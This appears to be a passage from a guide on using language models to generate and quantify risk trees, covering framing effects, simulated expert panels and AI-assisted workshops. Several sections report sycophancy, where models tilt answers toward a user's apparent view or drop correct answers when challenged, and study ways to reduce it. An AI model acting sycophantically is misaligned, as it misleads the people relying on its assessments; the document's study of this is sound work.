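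Gain and loss wording had much larger effects, but on older models. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) reports an experiment in which six models chose between a safe option and a gamble in four scenarios. In one, a disease outbreak threatens 600 people, and the safe option read either "200 people are saved for certain" or "400 people will die for certain". Loss wording made the models choose the safe option less often, by 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and up to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick.

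More information narrowed the gap for some of the models. When GPT-4.1 could read four cards of details about the options, its gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the details counted against the gamble, so they could have pushed GPT-4.1 toward the safe choice regardless of the wording.

All six models answered without a reasoning step. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues (2026), in which conversational models were sensitive to wording and reasoning models were not. They also cite a study of high-stakes advice in which seven models changed their category of recommendation in about a third of matched cases, depending on whether a probability described a gain or a loss. Most of those changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and few were reversals.

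The kind of content a prompt asks for also affects the answer. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), prompts that invited advice on managing a medical condition produced much more potentially risky content than neutral prompts did.

### The pilot without personas

Fröhling and colleagues came closest to testing how framing affects consequence trees. In their first pilot, the agents had no assigned attitudes, and more than 90% of the third-round consequences were risks. They then added the six attitudes, from alarmed to enthusiastic, and otherwise gave all six agents the same prompt. In the later runs, risks made up 53% of the consequences for the griefbot and 37% for the toy. The comparison is rough, because other parts of the method may have changed after the pilot.

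The task may have caused some of the original slant. The third-round definition of a systemic consequence, adapted from EU guidance on AI, refers to public safety and fundamental rights, so it could suggest harms even without the word "risk".

We can't tell whether the attitudes corrected this slant, because nobody knows what share of a griefbot's consequences will be harmful. The share of risks in the tree depends largely on which attitudes the researchers chose. Suppose pessimistic agents return 90% risks, optimistic agents return 20%, and all of them write equally long lists. Three of each would give 55% risks, four pessimists and two optimists would give 67%, and one pessimist and five optimists would give 32%.

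There is still a case for assigning attitudes, because readers can see which ones were chosen and argue with the choice, while a model's default slant is much harder to see. Fröhling and colleagues chose theirs to span the range of public opinion about AI.

For a risk assessment, though, balance may be the wrong goal. If 90% of the consequences were risks, as in the pilot, an average griefbot run would contain about 99 risks instead of 58. Giving the agents attitudes is worth that loss of risks only if it brings out ones that neutral agents miss. A team could check by running six neutral agents and six with attitudes, then counting the distinct plausible risks each group produces.

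Each agent also kept its attitude when it later labeled its own consequences as risks or benefits, so an enthusiastic agent could slant both the list and the labels. The researchers found no problem with the labels in the one run they checked, but using a neutral judge would remove the doubt about biased labeling.

Asking a model to take a role, such as funeral director or probate lawyer, tells it more specifically where to look for consequences than asking it to take an attitude. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) found that a model's judgments of what counted as a risk varied with the stakeholder whose perspective it took. A model had also invented the stakeholders, so the list could have left out some perspectives. A team would do better to base the roles on people who would use the product or deal with its effects.

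### A test of the wording

A team can measure the effect of wording on its own trees in an afternoon:

1. Write a neutral, a reassuring and an alarming request. All three should contain the same facts and ask for the same format and number of branches.
2. Run each version several times, with a new session for every run.
3. Have someone match the branches by meaning without knowing which request produced which tree.
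4. For each pair of trees, divide the number of shared branches by the number of different branches in the two trees together.
5. Compare the overlap between wordings with the overlap between repeats of one wording.

Suppose the reassuring request produces 30 branches, the alarming one produces 28, and the trees share 14. Together they contain 30 + 28 − 14 = 44 different branches, so the overlap is 14/44, or 0.32. Two runs of the same prompt also differ, so this figure needs to be compared with the overlap between repeats of one wording. If repeats overlap by about 0.30, the test shows no effect of wording. If they overlap by 0.60, two trees of this size would normally share about 22 branches, so changing the wording has reduced the number of shared branches by about eight.

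It matters to run each wording several times because chance differences between runs can look like an effect of the wording. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between runs of the same prompt on the same model accounted for about 34% of the variation in how many ideas the models gave.

Three runs of each wording are too few to tell whether the wording changes the tree. Six trees can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the clearest possible difference would arise by chance one time in ten. Five runs of each wording allow 126 splits, and a computer can count how many produce a gap at least as large as the observed one.

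A team should also test a second neutral wording, because the choice of neutral wording can change the result. In Parikh's experiment, models agreed with a "right?" question 17 points less often than with one neutral question, but only 1.4 points less often than with another. If the two neutral versions overlap by only 0.40, most of the drop in overlap from 0.60 to 0.32 comes from ordinary rephrasing rather than the user's apparent mood.

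A difference in length can also distort the result. If one request produces a tree with 15 branches and another produces one with 30, the trees' overlap can't exceed 0.50, even when the longer tree contains every branch of the shorter one.

The team should settle on its models, prompts and analysis rules before it sees any trees. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) ran an anchoring test with 2,430 combinations of these choices to show how they can change the conclusion.

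The overlap between the two sets of trees measures the size of the effect, but the missing branches are more useful. If the power cut appears in nine of ten trees from the alarming request and only one of ten from the reassuring request, the team knows that a confident manager's request would probably have left it out. Changing the tone in this way mainly tests for sycophancy. To test for anchoring, the team would keep the tone neutral and change the examples in the request. To test for task framing, it would ask for harms in one version and all consequences in the other.

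### Reducing the slant

The easiest way to reduce sycophancy is to hide the requester's view from the model that answers. In Dubois and colleagues' study, sycophancy fell most when one model turned the user's statement into a question and another answered only the question. Rewriting and answering in the same session helped less, but both methods worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

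Telling a model not to be sycophantic can backfire. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 both sides of 60 disputes and marked one side as the user's. It favored the user on average, but when told not to be sycophantic, it favored the other party. The best method was to show it the answer of a copy that hadn't been told which side was the user's. It still accepted the copy's answer more often when that answer favored the user (83% of the time, against 76%). A risk team can avoid this problem by using the copy's answer directly.

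When the team removes its opinions from a request, it must keep the evidence. It can cut "I trust the alarm" but must keep "the alarm failed in two of 40 tests". The team should also start a new session with memory switched off, since *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that earlier conversation often increases sycophancy.

Examples call for a different precaution. The team can make the first request without any, then ask about specific categories in later ones. If the model needs an example to learn the format, a branch about a bakery oven is less likely than one about a float switch to steer the analysis of a fuel tank. (A draft tree can anchor the people who review it, too.)

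Listing the branches in one session and assessing them in another keeps a slant in the first step from carrying over into the second. The prompt for the second session leaves out who asked and what depends on the assessment. Wu and colleagues likewise consider current models better suited to exploring hazards than to assessing risk on their own.

The judge's prompt can also introduce a slant. In *Context Over Content* (2026), model judges whose prompts stated what a low score would lead to were about 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points less likely, on average, to call borderline answers unsafe. Their written reasoning never mentioned the consequences, so reading it wouldn't have exposed the bias. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) cites a test that gave 14 model judges positive and negative versions of the same question. The verdicts were inconsistent in up to 66% of cases for some models. A team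 can ask both "could this happen?" and "is this impossible?", and send any branch with conflicting answers to a person.

Reviewers should also avoid challenging the model in the session where it wrote the tree, because it could drop a sound branch in response. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that the assistants of the time often gave up correct answers when a user expressed doubt and asked "Are you sure?"

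When the team can't find a neutral wording, it is useful to make both an alarming request and a reassuring one. The model might add a power cut in response to the first and a wall around the tank to contain the spill in response to the second. An event tree needs both kinds of branch, but the team will have a longer list to check.

*Framing Matters* (2026) notes that instructions, written reasoning and direct adjustments to a model's internal workings have given only partial protection against framing. The team should therefore repeat the wording test after applying a remedy. The remedy has worked if the reassuring and alarming trees overlap about as much as trees from two runs of the same request.

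## Putting probabilities on the branches

A team usually wants to know which branches are likely enough to act on, and language models will readily give a probability for any of them. In tests of models from 2025, estimates were accurate when the models could compare an unknown value with similar known ones. Nobody has shown that models can estimate the probability of a rare harm, and multiplying several estimates along a branch can turn small errors into a large one.

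### Long chains are less likely than they look

As in an event tree, the probability of a branch is the product of the conditional probabilities along it. Three links at 0.5 give 0.125, or one in eight. Even three links at 0.8 give only about 0.51.

In the griefbot branch, many families come to use avatars of the dead, many relatives then sue one another, and the lawsuits then overload the courts. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier steps have happened, the whole branch has a probability of 12.5%. Someone who reads only the last step may guess a much higher probability.

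People sometimes judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Models often avoid this error on tests, but not always for good reasons. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), the decision model Jev had to choose whether it was more probable that a person has a certain occupation or that the person has that occupation and belongs to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 trials of the original task but in none of the 500 trials of an edited version.

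In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, broke the conjunction rule in at most 10% of cases. But when given progressively stronger evidence, they changed their probabilities in the wrong direction in 27% to 47% of cases. A team that asks a model to update a branch after an incident should therefore check that the probability moved in the right direction.

### Linked steps and linked errors

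Multiplying average success rates gives the wrong answer when the steps share a cause. Suppose an attack has three steps. Half of the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, and the other half succeed 10% of the time. Each step has an average success rate of 0.5, and multiplying the three rates gives 0.125 for the whole attack. But most of the attackers who get past the first step are skilled, so the conditional probabilities are 0.5, 0.82 and about 0.89. Their product is 0.365, nearly three times as high.

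In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 22 experts and conclude that most current models of AI risk assume independence with little justification. The number of possible pairwise links also grows quickly, from 10 among five quantities to 45 among ten, which is a reason to keep a tree with probabilities small.

Conditional estimates can still have correlated errors. Suppose a branch has five links, each with a true probability of 0.5. If an estimator is 20% too high on three links and 20% too low on the other two, the errors mostly cancel and the product is only about 11% too high. If it is 20% too low on all five, the product is about a third of the true value. A single language model estimates every link from the same training and assumptions, so its errors may well be in the same direction.

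### Checking a model's numbers against each other

A team can ask for the same probability in two ways. In the fuel tank example, it could ask directly for the chance that nobody notices an overfill. It could also ask, in separate sessions, what share of overfills happen during a power cut and how likely people are to miss one with and without a cut. With the figures used earlier, the second method gives 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 2.8%. If the direct answer is 1%, the model has probably ignored the power cut.

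*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) applied this check to seven models in October 2026, using short invented records such as inspection logs. The two answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, so asking again and averaging the answers wouldn't remove them.

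Every model was less accurate when its two answers were far apart. This is partly arithmetic, since two very different answers can't both be close to the truth. The check is still useful because the team can run it without knowing the right answer.

Agreement between a model's direct answer and its breakdown is only weak evidence that either is right. On the log-odds scale that Potash used, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were about four times as far from the correct answers as from those implied by its own breakdown. Some of that error may not be the model's fault, because many records used words such as "usually" while the correct answer came from an exact number. But a model can still be consistent and wrong, for instance if it leaves the same cause out of both answers.

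### How a human panel fills in a risk model

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how experts can supply the numbers when there are few records. Their models of cyberattacks multiply the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The models break the chance of success into a series of steps, and the estimate for each step assumes that the earlier ones succeeded.

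The researchers start with a baseline for attackers who don't use AI, taken from incident records and reviewed by an expert. They then ask experts how AI would change each number. For example, they ask how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain kind of malware if it has full access to an AI model and a given programming task is the hardest that model can solve. The experts answer this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.

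The experts follow the IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each expert makes estimates alone.
2. The group discusses the estimates and the reasons for them.
3. Each expert can revise the estimates.
4. The organizers combine the revised estimates.

For each number, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. Asking for all four is meant to reduce overconfidence.

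Software then picks a random value for every node from the experts' ranges, calculates the total risk and repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. In each repetition, it takes all the values from one expert's ranges. If it mixed experts, an optimist's low estimates for some steps would often offset a pessimist's high estimates for others, and the totals would look more certain than they are.

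The method still leaves out some links. For example, it doesn't increase the number of attackers when attacks become more likely to succeed, although success would probably attract more of them. The experts' ranges also describe uncertainty about an average, so the method probably underestimates rare, extreme losses. One risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

To reduce that work, the same group tried simulated experts, which are language models given detailed expert personas. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine cyber risk models and had nine human experts estimate the effect of AI in the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were similar to the humans', but they gave lower estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers, lower total risk, and less uncertainty.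 The researchers advise against using the exact numbers from any of their models for decisions at this stage.

### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, use language models for every role on the panel. The Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s, collects experts' judgments in anonymous rounds. In the automated version:

1. A model takes on several personas. The cybersecurity panel has five, including a malware analyst, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
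2. Each persona receives the same evidence and independently writes an estimate with reasons.
3. Another copy of the model, the mediator, summarizes the estimates and arguments without saying who made them.
4. Each persona revises or confirms its estimate.
5. The software combines the final estimates, for example by taking their mean or median.

A three-round human Delphi study typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 in about 11 minutes for $11.

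The test of the panel's accuracy used three sets of cybersecurity tasks with published scores for 10 to 23 AI agents. The panel estimated one hidden score at a time from the others. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the other agents' average score gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The estimates were also fairly well calibrated. In groups of similar estimates, the average estimate differed from the average result by 1.6 to 4.1 points.

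Two of the three sets came out after the models' training data ended. For the third, when the models had to recall the scores without seeing the others, their errors were about three to four times as large. So memory alone doesn't explain the results.

These tests used only one round, without feedback, so they show that the models could estimate these scores, but not that the Delphi procedure helped.

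The estimates depended heavily on knowing which agents were involved. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tasks, the panels had little useful information, and the correlation fell to −0.22 on one set and −0.40 on another. Correlations can be negative even when the models aren't reasoning backward. Always guessing the average of the remaining scores, for example, produces a correlation of −1, because that average is slightly lower when the hidden score is high and slightly higher when it is low.

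The stated uncertainty was much less reliable than the estimates. The personas gave a plausible range for each score, but the true score fell inside it in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set. Feedback can make the stated uncertainty even less reliable. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points per task before feedback and by only 0.5 points after it. The personas had received no new evidence about ransomware, so their closer agreement did not justify more confidence. The same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points after feedback. A team can see more of the uncertainty by using several models and keeping the first-round estimates.

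### Repeating studies that used human experts

Agreement with human experts is a weak test when the experts disagree. In an earlier study by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), two human panels estimated how likely an attacker with AI help was to develop malware. Their estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's panel came within 5.0 points of one human panel, so it differed from the other by at least 11.6. Claude Opus 4.1's panel differed from that same human panel by 12.8 points. Both models gave higher probabilities for more capable AI, as the humans did, but we can't tell from the study whose estimates were right.

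In the repeated ransomware study, the models were close to the humans on probabilities but not always on quantities. These are the median estimates for the most capable AI, with the two rows multiplied in the last line:

| | Before AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

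Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were about six times the human figure for attackers and just over twice the figure for attempts, which together make its total 13 times as large. The written reasons didn't explain the gap, because both models mentioned the same limits on attackers, such as law enforcement, about equally often.

The reasons did help with another disagreement. According to the instructions, 30% of victims pay, and their payments average $550,000. The quantity to estimate was the average ransom across successful attacks. The human experts started from $550,000, but four of the five personas on each model started from 30% of that, or about $165,000. That reading was defensible given the wording. But if a risk model already has a step for whether the victim pays, entering $165,000 applies the 30% twice and makes the expected ransom less than a third of what it should be.

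The feedback round then made the Claude panel worse. The mediator pointed out that one estimate was much higher than the rest. The only persona that had started from $550,000 then cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because its answer was an outlier. On the GPT-5.1 panel, the persona in the same position kept its answer and said the others might be mixing two quantities. A mediator should therefore ask what each estimate measures before reporting that one of them is unusual.

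After the researchers clarified the question, every persona on both models gave a first estimate within 6% of $550,000. The researchers already knew the human answer when they reworded the question, so this isn't an independent test of accuracy. But it shows that a team can find and fix a misunderstanding in minutes if it reads the reasons given for the estimates.

In the last study repeated with the two models, Bamber and colleagues (2019) asked 22 ice experts how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, both models gave a median of about 65 millimeters, roughly half the experts' median of 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The models' estimates differed from the experts' even though the original study may have been in the training data.

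Lorenz and Fritz then gave GPT-5.1 measurements from after 2018, and its medians fell by 11% to 28%. The estimate for 2300 under high warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimeters. The new measurements covered only a few years and were close to the old trend, with margins of error larger than the changes. A lower estimate is reasonable, but nobody can yet check whether it should have fallen by a fifth. Another run without the new measurements would at least show how much the answer changes by chance.

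### Whether these tests apply to rare harms

Lorenz and Fritz treat the score tests as a minimum requirement, because a method that fails on values we can check shouldn't be trusted on unknown ones. Their panels passed, but the tests were much easier than estimating a rare harm. In one explanation, a persona placed GPT-4o between a stronger agent that scored 38% and a weaker one that scored 22.5%, and estimated about 30%. For an attack that has never happened, there are no known rates on either side. On one of the three sets, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than all the others, so the panel had to extrapolate beyond the scores it could see.

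The tests' error measure also suits common events better than rare ones. An error of five percentage points matters little when the true value is 40%. If the true value is one in 1,000, an estimate of one in 100 is off by less than one percentage point but ten times too high. A panel could therefore do very well on the score tests and still be wrong by a factor of ten on every rare branch.

Jackson and colleagues also warn that the models estimating AI risk are built in the same way as the systems under assessment, and that no records exist to check estimates of catastrophes that haven't happened. They suggest testing parts of the risk model instead, for example by measuring in an experiment how much AI helps novices with one step of an attack. At the fuel tank, the owners could test the alarm 200 times and compare the failure rate with the estimate of 0.05. This would replace one guess with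 a measurement, but it wouldn't validate the final figure, which also depends on how the parts combine.

### Why models rated cybersecurity risk lower than professionals did

*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) compared five models from 2025 with 50 security and IT professionals. The models and professionals rated the risk of each of 18 answers that a fictional supplier had given about its security, on a scale from 0 to 10. The models averaged 1.94 and the professionals 3.60. Among the professionals, senior staff and specialists averaged 3.87 and less experienced staff 3.12.

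The professionals and the models ranked the answers similarly, with a correlation of 0.81 between their average ratings. But correlation doesn't show whether one group gave higher ratings overall, and that difference could change what a company does. If a company followed up on every answer with an average rating of at least 3, it would check 17 of the 18 answers using the professionals' ratings and three using the models'.

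The models generally gave lower ratings than the professionals, but Pinto and colleagues can't conclude from this that the models underestimated the risk, because the supplier is fictional and there is no correct score. The professionals' own ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.44. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a higher rating than the professionals, scoring a software inventory that covered 85% of programs at 5.8, compared with their 5.5.

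Most of the supplier's answers were reassuring, such as a hardware inventory covering about 98% of equipment, so low ratings were reasonable if the answers were true. But experienced staff know that suppliers tend to describe their own security favorably, and they may have rated the situation they suspected rather than the one described. That suspicion would be useful in a real assessment, where a model that believes every answer would miss problems. The two groups may also have used the scale differently, since the instructions defined only its ends.

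Researchers would need real suppliers' answers and the results of later audits to find out who was right. They could also ask for something checkable, such as the probability that an audit will find a serious flaw within a year. Until then, the ratings are more useful for deciding which answers to check first than which to leave unchecked.

### Estimating human error

Many trees include a possible human error, such as the operator missing the fuel level. Human reliability analysis breaks the person's task into steps, looks at what could make each step harder, and estimates the probability of failure.

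Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, had Claude Opus 4.1 write two scenarios about a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear plant. The model then analyzed them with IDHEAS-ECA, a method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The scenarios were technically coherent, although some details may have come from different plants. Two experts in the method then found serious problems in the analysis:

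- It left out the narrative of events, the timeline and the task analysis that the method requires.
- It treated cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure as separate failures, although operators go back and forth between them. Adding these up could count one mistake twice.
- It used terms from other methods and gave some conditions a "positive" effect, which IDHEAS-ECA doesn't allow.
- It named the "dominant" ways to fail before anyone had calculated a probability.

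The test used a single model with little guidance, and the experts didn't review a human analyst's work for comparison. But any team can look for the last problem, a statement about which failure matters most without the numbers needed to support it.

*Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026), presented at the PSAM 18 conference in July 2026, proposed a way to expose such gaps. The model works through the method one step at a time, and each step specifies the information required and the sources allowed. Every claim gets a label, such as "unsupported", "analyst judgment required" or "reviewed and accepted". The model can't use general guidance to support a claim about a particular plant, and it can't prepare the inputs for a calculation until the unresolved assumptions are visible. If a necessary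 procedure is missing, the model has to stop and request it.

Hildebrandt gives an example but no test results. For the fuel tank, a model following the rules couldn't just state a 0.2 probability that the operator misses a silent overfill. It would have to label the figure "unsupported" until someone supplied the inspection schedule or records of past rounds. But like the logical checks on fault trees, the labels can't reveal a missing branch.

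## Using generated trees in expert workshops

A team still needs people who might think of the branches a model leaves out. In a workshop, they can list branches before they see the model's tree, start from that tree, or ask the model for help when they run out of ideas. The evidence is thin, but it favors having people list branches first and then using the model to look for gaps. In workshops from 2025, teams with AI help listed somewhat more risks, but not more novel ones. In the 2026 trial mentioned earlier, teams found more consequences when they started from a generated list of risks than from a human one, but no team started without a list.

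### How the order could matter

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, describes four ways in which a model's list can narrow what reviewers find:

- they look for the kinds of hazard that the list already contains;
- they spend most of their time checking listed items;
- they doubt their own idea if the model didn't have it;
- managers shorten the review because the draft took only minutes.

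Siddique then puts numbers on these effects. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and a model finds 65%. If the engineer starts from the model's list, the four effects multiply to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.10. The engineer then finds the hazards that the model missed at only a tenth of the normal rate, and the total is

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68

| Order of work | Hazards found |
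|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85% |
| Model first, then the engineer reviews | 68% |
| Engineer does the analysis, model does the paperwork | 84% |
| Three engineers and the model work separately, then merge | 88% |
| Engineer first, then the model looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique chose these inputs as illustrations and didn't measure them. The order of the last two rows means little, because the 88% includes a 12-point loss for blind spots that everyone shares and the 90% doesn't.

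When an engineer working alone would find 85% of the hazards and a model finds 65%, starting from the model's list beats working alone only if the engineer keeps more than about two-thirds of the normal ability to find what the model missed. If the engineer keeps only a tenth, the model would have to find about 84% of the hazards to break even. (Siddique gives 74%, which doesn't match the paper's own formula.) Nobody has measured how much of this ability safety engineers keep.

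The experiments on when to use a language model come from other fields. In *Timing Matters* (2025), writers who used one before thinking on their own had ideas closer to the model's than writers who used it afterwards. The second group produced slightly more ideas, but the difference could be due to chance.

Starting with the model did not lower doctors' overall scores in a randomized trial with 70 US doctors. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors scored 75% on diagnostic cases without AI, 82% when they consulted a customized version of GPT-4 after forming their own view, and 85% when they started with it. The difference between the last two scores could be due to chance, although doctors who started with AI did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

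But GPT-4 scored 87% on these cases by itself, so doctors who followed it usually gained. Teams can't assume the same benefit in hazard analysis. When four models wrote HAZOP worksheets on their own, at most 37% of the scenarios were valid. Even in the medical trial, doctors' scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they consulted the AI.

The trial also showed that the order affects the model. When the prompt included a doctor's three initial diagnoses, GPT-4's own list contained all three in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the prompt left them out. Instructing GPT-4 to analyze each case independently first didn't prevent this effect, which resembles sycophancy. A team that wants an independent list from a model should therefore keep its own list out of the prompt.

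### Help when ideas run out

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes a tool that helped teams only when they asked, tested in ten workshops with 54 people in mid-2025. An earlier version had posted its own ideas every few minutes. Participants found it intrusive, and one called it "patronising". The final version, built on GPT-4.1, could give a hint of a few words about an unexplored area, write a complete risk, group similar notes or find related incidents.

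Six teams assessed a chatbot companion, and four assessed a system that monitors kidney patients and allocates transplants. Half the teams in each group had the tool. Two chatbot teams started from an empty page. The other eight teams used either a Futures Wheel or empathy mapping, in which participants consider what a particular user would see, hear, think and feel.

The chatbot teams with AI produced 48% more "impacts", but this figure counts benefits, risks and mitigations together:

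| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without | Kidney, with AI | Kidney, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

For risks alone, the gain was 20% for the chatbot and 10% for the kidney system. Govers and colleagues report a 22% gain in impacts for the kidney system, but that figure matches only the benefits. The gain calculated from the totals is 41%.

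Even the smaller gains are uncertain, because for each product and method there was only one team with AI and one without. A single talkative team could have produced much of the difference. The kidney teams with AI also had more members in total (14 against 11), and they listed fewer risks per person (3.3 against 3.8).

Five raters then scored each item. For the chatbot, the risks from teams with AI scored higher on plausibility (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and severity (3.56 against 3.30). For the kidney system, these scores hardly differed, although the risks from teams with AI were more specific to the product. Novelty didn't rise significantly for either product (1.83 against 1.80 out of 3 for the chatbot, and 1.80 against 1.70 for the kidney system).

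Govers and colleagues conclude that AI helps most when the team knows enough to build on its suggestions. That is plausible, but the raters worked in law or AI engineering and may not have been able to tell a good transplant risk from a mediocre one. That would also explain why the kidney scores were similar.

Teams with the AI produced 380 items, 119 more than the other teams. Fewer than 25% of those 380 items, or fewer than 95, came directly from the AI. People must therefore have written some of the extra items, either because the AI gave them ideas or because those teams were more productive anyway.

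Teams mostly turned to the tool when they were stuck or short of time. One participant said that nobody wanted to use it before the team had come up with its own ideas, so in practice people often went first in these sessions too. Another recalled that under pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said". This is one person's impression, but it is a good reason to ask the tool for help well before the end of a session.

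The chatbot teams with AI also felt less anxious and more confident about carrying out a risk assessment (3.80 versus 3.03 out of 5). We don't know whether this confidence was justified, because the study had no reference list for counting the important risks each team missed.

In these workshops, people's risks were more systemic and long-term than the AI's, which mostly concerned what the model could or couldn't do. This seems to contradict the griefbot study, in which agents wrote more society-wide risks than people did. The difference is probably due to the prompts, since the griefbot agents had to write systemic consequences, whereas the workshop tool was prompted to write one "specific, actionable" risk in under ten words.

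### A starting list from simulated stakeholders

Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, a study from September 2026, tried to make the generated list itself more varied. The method has three stages:

1. **Find the stakeholders.** The software starts with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, end user and regulator. A language model plays each role and names others who affect the product or whom it affects. The software merges similar roles and repeats the process until no new ones appear or it reaches a limit. This is called snowballing.
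2. **Link them.** An arrow runs from each role to the roles it named. The software drops weak links and breaks loops, so that ideas travel in one direction. In a "small-world" network, most links stay within clusters of related roles and a few connect the clusters. Each agent sees only the risks from the roles that point to it, then writes its own.
3. **Rank the risks.** Each role gets a betweenness score, which measures how often it lies on the shortest path between two other roles. A risk's score is the sum of the scores of all the roles that raised it.

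Suppose that in a network for the fuel tank, only the site electrician connects the people who run the tank with the people who run the power supply. A risk that the electrician raised, such as a power cut that silences the alarm, would move up the list because every path between the two groups passes through the electrician. Ranking roles by their number of links could instead favor the plant manager, who deals with everybody and may raise risks that everybody already knows.

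Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a chatbot companion but don't name the language model they used. These are some of their novelty scores, with all the networks ranked by betweenness:

| Method | Novelty out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Single model | 2.32 |
| Several agents, no network | 2.98 |
| Small-world network, five fixed roles | 2.36 |
| Small-world network, about 30 fixed roles | 3.12 |
| Random network, snowballed roles | 3.22 |
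| Small-world network, snowballed roles | 3.48 |

The full method scored just over 1.1 points higher than a single model. Most of that gain appears to come from finding more stakeholders. With only five roles, the network did about as well as the single model, while replacing the small-world network with a random one lowered the score by only 0.26 points. A team without this software could probably get much of the benefit by asking a model who else the product affects, then asking for risks from each of those points of view.

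The novelty scores are seriously limited because they can't show whether any method went beyond the risks that people had already listed in workshops. The researchers compared the generated risks with 244 workshop risks and counted only the 108 (44%) that matched any generated risk, so a new risk didn't count, however good it was. The scores measure only which method reproduced the more novel risks on the human list. Because the 108 matches are the total for all methods, no single method covered more than 44% of that list.

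The ratings are doubtful too. The highest score, 5 out of 5, went to a simulated parent's concern that a child might rely too much on the chatbot and fail to develop real relationships. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had documented this harm, so a high score doesn't mean a risk would be new to people who work on chatbots.

The human list may also include risks suggested by AI. Zhou and colleagues took it from eight of the chatbot workshops in Govers and colleagues' project, and those eight had 45 participants. The project's paper describes only five chatbot workshops, with 26 participants, that had no AI tool, so some of the "practitioner" risks probably came from teams that could ask GPT-4.1 for ideas.

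### The trial with eleven teams

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the generated risks helped people. They recruited 40 young, frequent chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, and divided them into 11 teams. Six teams received a report with generated risks, and five received one with the same number of risks from the human workshops. Every team then filled in a Futures Wheel. These are the average numbers of risks per team:

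| Ring of the wheel | Started from generated risks | Started from human risks |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| Third | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Total | 21.1 | 15.6 |

All of the gain was in the second and third rings, which people usually find harder to fill. But the paper reports no significance test, and with so few teams, one or two unusual ones could strongly affect the result.

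The researchers counted and categorized the teams' risks but didn't report how plausible they were. Some of the five or six extra risks per team might be rejected in a review, because later rings tend to contain less plausible risks. In Govers and colleagues' chatbot workshops, the average plausibility of Futures Wheel risks fell from 3.69 in the first ring to 3.55 in the second and 3.32 in the third.

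The wording of the two reports may explain part of the gain. The human list had short entries such as "Possibilities of scams" and "Difficulties in legislating effectively", while the generated list had full sentences, including one about users who misunderstand medication advice and take their medicine incorrectly. Consequences are easier to identify when an entry names a person and an event.

Every team received a list, so the trial can't show that either list was better than none. Zhou and colleagues present their tool as a way to prepare for a workshop and warn against using it to avoid consulting the people affected.

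### What a starting list hides

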